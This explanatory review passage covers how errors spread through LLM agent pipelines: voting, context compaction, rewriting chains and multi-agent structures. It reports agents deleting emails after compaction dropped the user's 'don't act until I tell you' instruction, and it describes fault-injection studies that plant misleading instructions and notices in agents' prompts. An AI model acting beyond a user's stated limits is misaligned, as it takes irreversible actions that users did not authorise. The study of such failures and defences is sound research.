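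On a wider range of problems, the benefit was smaller. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, barely changed which tests a program failed. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs.

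### How often language models share a mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
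| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two of three voters are wrong, a wrong answer wins only if both choose it. If they choose different wrong answers, the vote splits three ways and the pipeline can repeat the vote.

On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between those with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. The greater overlap between accurate models, noted in the previous section, remained after allowing for these factors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

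Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, since many questions contain one tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the measured agreement, because two accurate models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. That might explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

More recent tests show that voting can gain little when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. A verifier that could recognise the right answer could have raised accuracy far more than a vote.

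A majority vote can be more accurate than its best voter and still lose much of the possible gain because the voters share errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at council meetings with three methods built on the same model. The methods were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 94.3% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and no debate among the judges beat its strongest member.

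### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

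For each move, the MAKER system made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which became the input to the next step, so no prompt had to include the full history of moves.

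For each step, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with the probability given earlier for a lead of d votes, with d = k. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | Practically zero |
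| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and every step was correct. The compounding formula still applies, because a wrong move that won its vote would have gone into the next step uncorrected. Voting worked by making f, the chance of a new error in the two-state model, extremely small.

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At the same 0.2% error rate, a 95% chance of completing a billion steps takes k = 4 instead of 3, so each step needs about a third more calls. The total number of calls therefore grows slightly faster than the number of steps. Larger steps take much more computation, because an answer counts as a correct vote only if every move in it is right. At a 1% error rate per move, asking for 100 moves at a time multiplies the computation per move by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies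 it by about 23,000.

The system also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than about 750 tokens, and asked again. Answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the system accepted long answers, especially if it also tried to repair bad formatting. Malformed answers often came from faulty reasoning about the puzzle, and repairing them allowed wrong answers to count as votes.

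One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for this step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto a peg where it didn't belong. Two of these answers contain the same illegal move but different resulting positions, because one put the disk at the start of the list and the other at the end. The system compared the move and position together, so it counted the two answers as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes, and the wrong move would have had more support against the right one.

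### Work without a short answer

Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to work out how to divide the task. The position of the disks contained all the information needed for the next step. Each step had one right answer, short enough for a program to compare character by character, and nearly all steps were about equally easy. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but the researchers chose it to test reliable execution. Their main experiment did not test what they call insight, the ability to come up with a plan.

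A first test of planning used multiplication. Agents built on gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals and on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The agents had to work out how to split the problems themselves this time, but multiplication still has exact answers and well-known methods.

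Programming is closer to open-ended work. Two correct programs may have no line in common, but they should return the same results, so a pipeline can run them and vote on the outputs. The coding experiments used this method on tasks with precise specifications, where shared mistakes limited how many errors voting could correct. *MAKER* had almost no shared mistakes. Two of its test runs on the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common.

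Written reports can't be compared this way. Five reports on the warehouse will all be worded differently, so exact matching would give each report one vote. The agents could instead vote on the growth rate and on whether to rent, then write the report. The vote can correct the false $4.8 million if each agent writes its own database query instead of starting from a shared figure, and if most of them exclude refunded orders.

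## Summaries, context compaction and rewriting by other agents

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file, query and reply in a long task adds to an agent's working history. When the history nears that limit, most agent software has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. Text is also replaced when one agent in a team rewrites another's report. Either kind of replacement can remove an error or create one.

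### One history and two summaries

Suppose the warehouse agent has filled its context window. The table shows four items from its history and how each might appear in a good summary and a bad one.

| In the history | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| The manager: "Don't contact the landlord until I approve the terms" | Get approval before contacting the landlord | Left out |
| The first query gave sales of $4.8 million; a second one, without refunds, gave $4.4 million | Sales were $4.4 million | Sales were $4.8 million |
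| The agent: "Last year's $4.0 million may include refunds too" | Last year: $4.0 million, refunds not checked | Last year: $4.0 million |
| The agent: "Heating is probably part of the rent" | Find out whether the rent covers heating | The rent covers heating |

The good summary absorbs an error, because later stages will never see the $4.8 million. The bad one brings that error back after the agent had corrected it. It also removes a doubt, turns a guess into a fact and drops an instruction, so the agent may call the landlord without permission. Nothing in the bad summary looks wrong, so the agent would have to go back to the full history or query the database again to discover the damage.

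### Models that continue their own mistakes

Dropping old mistakes can help even if no later step uses them, because seeing old mistakes can lead a model that answers directly to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues, whose running-sum test the first section described, call this effect self-conditioning. In each turn of the test, the model got one of 100 common words and had to look up its number in a list and add it to the sum.

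An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong, so an old error carried forward didn't count as a new one. With a fully correct history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the harm came from the planted errors rather than the length of the history.

Gemma 3 12B kept the sum correct for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This task suits a shortened history unusually well because the model needs only the latest sum and the next word. Asking models to recheck their sums worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

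Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Qwen3 reasoning models didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning, so they may treat each turn independently. Their written reasoning didn't refer to previous answers.

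Sums are a narrow test, so the researchers also read annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, tested the effect of a single wrong value. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed a ledger and began each line with the number of records so far. It made no counting error in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Serval then raised one count in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high at least 16 steps later. The error had a gain of 1, and the model had continued from its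 previous count, as the task asked. When a program stated the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

In a harder version, a block of irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When the correct count was also stated before every message, no runs had errors, while 19 of 20 runs had errors with neutral text of the same length. In another set of runs, the program gave the correct count only once, just after the first error, and this was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that made an error, five never returned to the correct count, and four recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again.

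A summary could replace a series of wrong counts with one correct count. Serval's reminders came from a program that had the correct answer, but a model that summarises its own history would probably copy the wrong count, and the summary would then be the only record left.

### Losing the user's instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether agents still follow a user's instructions after compaction. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Its software compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens, and the next message told the agent to continue but did not permit any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

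The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which may explain why repeating the instruction wasn't always enough.

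Wang and colleagues then tested 15 such constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens. They put each constraint in the user's first message, which said it applied for the rest of the session. The compactors, which included two methods that only delete text, kept 17% of the constraints on average. A second model also had to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint.

To fix this, the researchers stored constraints separately. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copied any constraints into a list, and the software added that list after the summary.

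| Type of history | Constraint kept in summary | Constraint kept in list | Correct choice, summary only | Correct choice, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using tools | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

With the summary alone, the model did little better than chance. The list worked well because the small model had one simple task and short texts to read. The list also left the task summary unchanged, so engineers can add it to an existing agent.

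The chat result probably exaggerates the loss. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied. But compaction also lost most constraints in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues found 126 constraints in the software issues that coding agents had worked on, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. In tests with constraints planted in longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the history and the prompt.

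Summaries of shorter histories lost fewer constraints, keeping up to about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. Compacting earlier would shorten each history, but a long session would then need more compactions. If each of ten compactions independently kept a constraint 90% of the time, the constraint would survive all ten only 35% of the time. That is about the same as the 36% that gpt-oss-120b kept when it summarised 100,000 tokens at once with the better of two prompts. The independence assumption may be too pessimistic, since a constraint could be easier to keep once it is in a short summary.

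### Weakening the effect of recent events

Compaction can also make an agent lose track of what it has just done. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. Agents can usually look up a forgotten fact again in AppWorld, so poor results after compaction can't be put down simply to lost information.

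The researchers stopped runs of MiniMax-M3 at the same decision points and varied how much of the recent history they gave it. For each version, they sampled 24 possible next actions and compared them with the actions the model chose when given the full history, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions and 1 means no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when the model was given an older summary followed by the recent events in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when they were left out. Summarising the recent events therefore reduced the difference by 0.056, which is 40% of the 0.140 reduction from including them in full.

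Agents given summaries were also less likely to end a run. Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next step just before the point where a run had ended. At the tightest limit, the agent ended the run in 45% of samples when it had a summary, compared with 67% when it had the full history and 77% when it had only the most recent part of the history, kept verbatim. An agent that doesn't recognise that its task is complete may repeat an action.

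The researchers restarted agents from 590 points where compaction had occurred. On their first step, agents with a new summary made about 11 more failed actions per 100 than agents that still had the recent events in full. They also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second step on. Some of this extra work recovers lost information and so absorbs the damage, but it takes time, and repeating a payment or a message would do new damage.

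Compaction also made results less consistent. With the full history, MiniMax-M3 completed 94.0% of tasks in at least one of two runs and 77.4% in both. With the best existing summary prompt, the figures were 83.3% and 59.5%. The share of tasks completed in only one of the two runs therefore rose from about 17% to 24%.

### Whether rewriting or shortening does the harm

Every summary both shortens the history and rewrites it. Deleting part of the history only shortens it, so comparing the two can show whether the harm comes from shortening or rewriting. The table shows AppWorld success rates with a limit of 4,096 tokens. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, and LLMLingua-2 is a small model that deletes the words it judges least useful.

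| What the agent sees | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Most recent part only | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| History shortened by LLMLingua-2 | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| Summary with OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summary with an improved prompt | 77.1% | 84.5% |

Shortening the context does harm by itself, since keeping only the most recent part lowered both models' scores by more than 20 points. OpenClaw's summaries worked better than this with MiniMax-M3 and worse with Kimi, so rewriting can either reduce the damage or add to it. On another set of AppWorld tasks, MiniMax-M3 did about as well with the most recent part as with a summary at limits of 4,000 tokens and above, but at the tightest limit it completed 72.8% of tasks with a summary and 42.2% without one.

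The improved prompt shows that much of the loss came from how the models wrote their summaries. Min and colleagues had MiniMax-M3 write three summaries at each of 12 points in training tasks and let the agent continue from each one. They ranked the summaries by how many extra failed or repeated actions followed. The model then saw the best and worst summary from each point and proposed new instructions for writing summaries. The researchers tested five proposals on a separate set of tasks and chose the best one.

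Kimi did slightly better with the new instructions than with its full history, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The instructions came from tests with MiniMax-M3, so they were tailored to AppWorld but not to Kimi. They may work less well in settings where, unlike in AppWorld, an agent can't look things up again.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the last five turns and compressing with LLMLingua-2 both lost almost all the constraints from the user's first message. Summaries lost most of them, but kept more than either deletion method. So recent events are safest when the agent keeps them word for word, but old instructions need to be stored separately.

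In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that rewriting need not be worse than deletion. They treat compaction as a message from a sender who knows the history to a receiver who must later answer a question about it. The sender must write the message before knowing the question. A sender who may write anything can always copy out the items that deletion would keep, so rewriting never needs more space than deletion and sometimes needs less.

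Suppose the warehouse agent must remember exactly which of 16 possible suppliers a company uses, and each supplier's name takes 4 bits. An agent that can only keep or delete names needs 64 bits, because the company might use all 16. An agent that can rewrite the list needs only 16 bits, one yes or no for each supplier. For n suppliers, where n is a power of two and at least four, the first agent needs n log₂ n bits and the second needs n.

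Models don't necessarily find such efficient summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise it. They stated in the prompt that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. With the full list, the model answered 2% of questions wrongly. After compaction, it answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrongly in three runs, no better than guessing.

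The summaries were about 500 times smaller than the list. A Bloom filter, a table of bits that records which items are in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at that size. By the paper's formula, even the best possible filter that never misses a listed address would have been wrong about 26% of the time. Shortening the list this much therefore made many of the errors unavoidable, but not all. The model had described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, which doesn't help to decide whether a particular address was there. This is one unusual task, and most agents would keep such a list in a file.

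Later compactions start from the earlier summary, so by the data-processing inequality they can't restore information that summary lost unless the agent rereads the saved history.

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) propose a way to shorten an agent's history without having a model summarise it. The agent labels each part of its work as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them, and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the context runs out of space, a program deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their results still exist in the files. It deletes exploration only after the actions that relied on it, and never deletes a user's message. One agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task.

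That comparison also shows that the agent could do each task without remembering the others. The result is good evidence that a long session need not make an agent worse, but weaker evidence that the program keeps everything a long task requires. The method also depends on correct labels, because the program may delete information too early if the agent labels exploration as action. The agent still does some rewriting, since it writes a short description of each exploration that stays when the program removes the details.

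Deletion can distort a history too. If a program removes the warehouse agent's second query and keeps the first, only the wrong figure of $4.8 million remains. Removing the word "probably" makes the guess about heating read as a fact, just as a careless summary would.

### Chains of agents that rewrite an answer

When several agents rewrite an answer in turn, each has a chance to correct it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own.

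Jamshidi and colleagues split every answer into separate claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score combines a language model's judgment with a comparison against reference facts, so it isn't simply the share of false claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first to 0.272 for the last, a drop of 36%. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They conclude that rewriting suppresses hallucinations but loses some correct detail.

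But the agents also ran on different models, and the published averages show that each model always had the same position in these chains. The first agents scored 0.413 in chains of two and 0.422 in chains of three, which average to 0.418, the overall score of GPT-5.3. The third agents scored 0.272, the overall score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3 was always the second agent. The score could therefore have fallen because the last model writes answers that score better, even if no agent corrected anything.

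The researchers also tried all six possible orders of the three models.

| Order | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, Llama | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5.3, Llama | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, Llama, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Llama, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

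GPT-5.3 appears both first and last in these results, which allows a fairer comparison. It scored 0.418 when it wrote first and averaged 0.332 when it wrote last, a drop of about 20%. With Llama last instead, the average was 0.267. So a little over half of the total drop of about 0.15 remains when the model stays the same, and the rest comes from changing the last model. This estimate is rough, since it compares two sets of runs, and the paper gives no scores for the other two models writing first.

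In this comparison, GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was nearly the same when it wrote first (0.792) as when it wrote last (0.790). The larger drop in the main runs therefore seems to come mostly from ending with Llama, which had a lower accuracy score, rather than from rewriting itself.

GPT-5.3 may have achieved its remaining improvement by borrowing good passages from the earlier answers or writing more cautiously after reading them, rather than by correcting errors. Revision by a single model, a form of review with repair, also lowered the score, from 0.418 to 0.371.

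Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as less wrong, 21.3% as unchanged errors and 7.3% as errors that got worse. They counted another 11.4% as deleted because these had no counterpart in the next answer. Deleting a false claim improves an answer's average score without correcting anything, and deletion can also remove true information. Some of these claims may instead have been reworded too heavily for the matching program to recognise.

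### Errors that become harder to find

A wrong figure can become harder to detect as agents rewrite it. After the warehouse agent's incorrect $4.8 million has become 20% growth, a reviewer has to find both years' sales and repeat the calculation. If another agent then changes that to "demand is surging", the reviewer has no figure to check. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes injected figures becoming harder to detect as they turn into derived numbers and then into prose.

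An error's escape probability is the chance that every check misses it. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong figures in their original form, 30% once they have become derived numbers and 10% once they are prose. With a check at each of the three points, the escape probability is

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.25

If reviewers caught 60% of the remaining errors at each of three checks, only 6% would escape. If the only check came at the end, when the figure has become prose, 90% would escape. These rates are invented, but they show why three checks may catch far fewer errors than the first check's catch rate would suggest.

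A chain can reduce its average error and still make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a report contains ten claims, four of them wrong. The next agent deletes three obvious mistakes but keeps a false sales figure and bases its recommendation on it. The share of wrong claims falls from four in ten to one in seven, but the recommendation is still wrong. The remaining errors are the ones the agent was least able to recognise, so another agent with the same information may miss them too.

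Whether agents correct an error also depends on what they can check. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent saw the original question, and the questions covered topics that language models know from training. An agent could therefore ignore a false statement about photosynthesis and write a correct one. An agent that sees only another agent's report on a company's sales can make a false figure more or less prominent but can't replace it with the right one.

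Recording where a figure came from makes the error easier to find later. If the summary says "20% growth, based on $4.8 million from the first sales query", a reviewer three agents later can rerun that query and discover the refunds.

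## Linear workflows, review loops and hubs

Whether an error survives depends partly on how the stages are connected: which agents read whose output, and whether work can go back for correction. Suppose four agents share the warehouse task. One queries the database, one calculates growth, one writes the recommendation and one checks it. A developer can connect them in several ways:

- In a line, each agent reads only the previous agent's output. The checker sees "sales rose 20%" but not the sales data.
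- In a review loop, the checker can also send the report back to be redone.
- With a shared store, all agents read and write one common record, so the checker can find the monthly totals that the first agent retrieved.
- Around a hub, a coordinator hands out the work and combines the results. It can notice that two agents' figures disagree, but if the coordinator itself believes the $4.8 million, every agent starts from it.

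Real systems often mix these designs.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected faults into three multi-agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents that write code in a linear workflow but also read from a shared store. Table-Critic answers questions about tables in a review loop, where a judge checks each answer and, if it looks wrong, has other agents criticise and revise it. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, here to shop on a simulated website.

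The 15 types of fault fall into three groups by method:

- Four change a prompt. They give an agent two conflicting roles, order it to trust another agent's output, or make the user's request contradictory or vague.
- Eight rewrite what an agent produces or remembers. They create an unworkable plan, lost information, invented facts, lost memory, an over-compressed history, a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a malformed one.
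- Three redirect messages, by repeating them, returning them to the sender or sending them to the wrong agents.

The robustness score is the share of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves with one. If a system solves 100 tasks without a fault and still solves 44 of them with a bad plan, it scores 44%. The table contrasts weaker and stronger results for the same fault.

| Fault | Weaker result | Stronger result |
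|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | MetaGPT: 44% (DeepSeek-V3), 56% (GPT-5) | Table-Critic: above 89% |
| Lost information | Camel: about 67% | MetaGPT: above 90% |
| Conflicting roles | MetaGPT: 24% to 32% | Table-Critic: 91% (DeepSeek-V3), 79% (GPT-5) |
| Contradictory or vague request | MetaGPT: at most 14% | Table-Critic: 17% to 41% |
| Order to trust earlier output | MetaGPT and Camel: 0% | Table-Critic: 71% (DeepSeek-V3), 6% (GPT-5) |

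MetaGPT's agents follow the plan they receive, so an unworkable plan can stop all later work, whereas Table-Critic's judge can reject the result and have it redone. Lost information did MetaGPT little harm because later agents could find it in the shared store. The store helped less with invented facts, where MetaGPT scored 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. To correct these, an agent had to compare them with the original task, which GPT-5 did more successfully.

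No system coped well with a damaged request. If the injector changes "sort by revenue, descending" to "organise the data appropriately", every agent works from the vague version, and review cannot recover the original. Some agents recognised the problem but had no way to ask the user. Wrong facts also do far more harm when every agent receives them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, they reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points when they were in the shared input and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw them.

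Message faults were the easiest to absorb. MetaGPT scored above 93% on all three because fixed rules removed duplicates, broke cycles and delivered to each agent only the messages meant for its role. A program can detect a repeated message without interpreting its content, just as a schema check can reject a malformed call. The other two systems have no comparable message-handling mechanism, so Jia and colleagues could not inject these faults into them.

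### Noticing, fixing and finishing

Three further measures track how a system responds to a fault. The first is the share of runs in which the system reacts to the fault. Among the runs in which it reacts, the second is the share in which it fixes the fault locally, and the third is the share in which it finishes the task. If a system reacts in 80 of 100 runs, and in those 80 it fixes the fault 60 times and finishes the task 50 times, it scores 80%, 75% and 62.5%.

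When the fault was a wrong tool or a wrong or malformed argument, the systems reacted in at least 85% of runs and fixed every fault they reacted to. Yet in some cases they finished only slightly more than 61% of tasks. Some faults may have done damage that the local repair didn't undo, and some runs would have failed even without a fault.

The first measure, reaction rate, is less informative for faults in meaning. Jia and colleagues report a reaction rate of 100% for the order to trust earlier output, but MetaGPT and Camel then failed every task. An agent can count as reacting without recognising that anything is wrong.

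The robustness score doesn't account for run-to-run variation. Each task had only one clean run, and Camel solved just 33% to 38% of its tasks, so chance may explain part of its losses. Chance explains far less of MetaGPT's losses, because MetaGPT solved 99% of its tasks with GPT-5.

The systems also did different tasks (programming, answering questions about tables, and shopping), so the 45-point gap between MetaGPT and Table-Critic on bad plans reflects differences in both structure and task. Answers about a table may be easier to review, because the judge can presumably reread the table.

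Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, reduced this problem by building four structures in the same software and collecting 102 runs of each. The types of failure followed the same broad pattern as in 851 runs of existing systems. Linear workflows tended to lose or ignore information, and hubs tended to fail at verification. Equal peers waited for one another or confused their roles, and agents with a shared store drifted from the original request as later readers reinterpreted earlier messages. A shared store can therefore preserve information while its meaning changes. The study classifies failures but doesn't measure how often each structure absorbs an error.

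### A judge that is told not to judge

Jia and colleagues told the judge in Table-Critic's loop to trust the answer writer unconditionally, then inserted mistakes into the writer's reasoning. The loop could recover only if the judge did not follow that instruction. With GPT-5, the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 94% of cases, which kept the revision stage from starting, and the loop scored 6%. With DeepSeek-V3, the judge usually challenged the reasoning anyway, and the same loop scored 71%.

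Jia and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make a system less robust when recovery depends on ignoring a bad instruction. This held in their experiment, but it doesn't make disobedience a useful safeguard, because a model that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones. GPT-5 also handled bad plans and invented facts better than DeepSeek-V3 did in MetaGPT.

The instruction to trust removed the loop's only check, which left GPT-5's version little better than a linear workflow. Disobeying the instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 only because Table-Critic had a revision stage that the judge could start. MetaGPT and Camel scored 0%. A developer can make the check harder to disable by having a program run it, because changing a prompt doesn't stop a program from running a test or repeating a database query.

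### One faulty agent in a team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first posted in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much the team's score fell. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now far behind the best models. In some runs they rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes. In others they changed its messages directly, by default altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message.

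Scores fell by 23.7 points in linear workflows, 10.5 points in flat teams whose members talk as equals, and 5.5 points in hierarchical teams. In the paper's conclusion, the drops for hierarchical teams are larger, at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but these teams still rank as the most resilient.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one hierarchical system, one of two debaters was faulty and a judge heard both. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code, so later agents had no second version to compare it with. The advantage may therefore come more from having a second answer than from the hierarchy. The mix of tasks may also exaggerate the differences. One linear and one flat system did only programming, where faulty agents did the most harm, while both hierarchical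 systems did all four tasks.

A linear workflow can absorb many more errors if its agents are allowed to challenge each other's work. In a workflow with an analyst, a coder and a tester, a faulty coder reduced the share of correct programs from 76.2% to 43.3%. When Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, the share rose to 70.7%. When they instead added an agent that inspected and corrected every message, it rose to 74.4%, and with both changes it rose to 75.0%. The agents could apparently already recognise many of the mistakes but did not check for them unprompted.

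An injected error can improve the result. In one Camel run, the researchers added an error to Fibonacci code that already contained one. The second agent noticed only the new error, but the first agent corrected both while revising the code. An obvious error can thus trigger a review that also finds a less obvious one. Similarly, three systems performed better when the share of faulty lines per message rose from 40% to 60%, because the errors became easier to notice.

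### How far a mistake spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with an equation borrowed from models of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i has adopted the claim after round t. Let β be the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim makes another adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

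The product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it from at least one source.

The table applies the equation to five agents with β = 0.5 and δ = 0. One agent starts with the claim, and every agent writes once per round.

| Structure | Agents with the claim after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
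| Line, starting with the first agent | 40% | 51% |
| Hub, starting with a worker | 50% | 70% |
| Hub, starting with the coordinator | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 92% | 99% |

Xie and colleagues use the equation to derive the rule that a rare claim starts to grow if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into one another. For these five agents, ρ is 0 in a one-way line, 2 around a hub and 4 when everyone reads everyone. The rule therefore never predicts growth in a line, but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. The rule is poorly suited to a pipeline whose last agent writes the answer, because one pass down the line is enough to cause a failure.

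The researchers fitted the equation to runs in which five agents could repeat a random codeword. In the line, the codeword reached 92% of agents on average. The curves fit well, but each had two adjustable parameters and only four data points. A codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to correct it, and the fitted δ was close to zero in every structure. The fitted β was 0.92 in the line, 0.67 around the hub and 0.37 when every agent read every other. Agents with four sources apparently repeated each one less readily than agents with one source did, so a β measured in one structure can't be assumed to hold in another.

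In a second experiment, the first agent's system instructions included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers tested six software frameworks. In linear workflows the notice spread one agent at a time, while in the hub built with LangGraph it reached most agents by the second step. By the end it had reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, which was linear. Linear workflows slowed the notice but seldom stopped it, even though some of the teams included a reviewer.

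The notice's starting point mattered much more in the hub frameworks. When it started with the coordinator, the infection rate was 100% in both. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A coordinator can therefore absorb most errors from its workers and still pass its own on to all of them. Wang and colleagues found a naturally occurring example in CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager directs a group. In 20% of its failed runs, the manager had given the group the wrong task.

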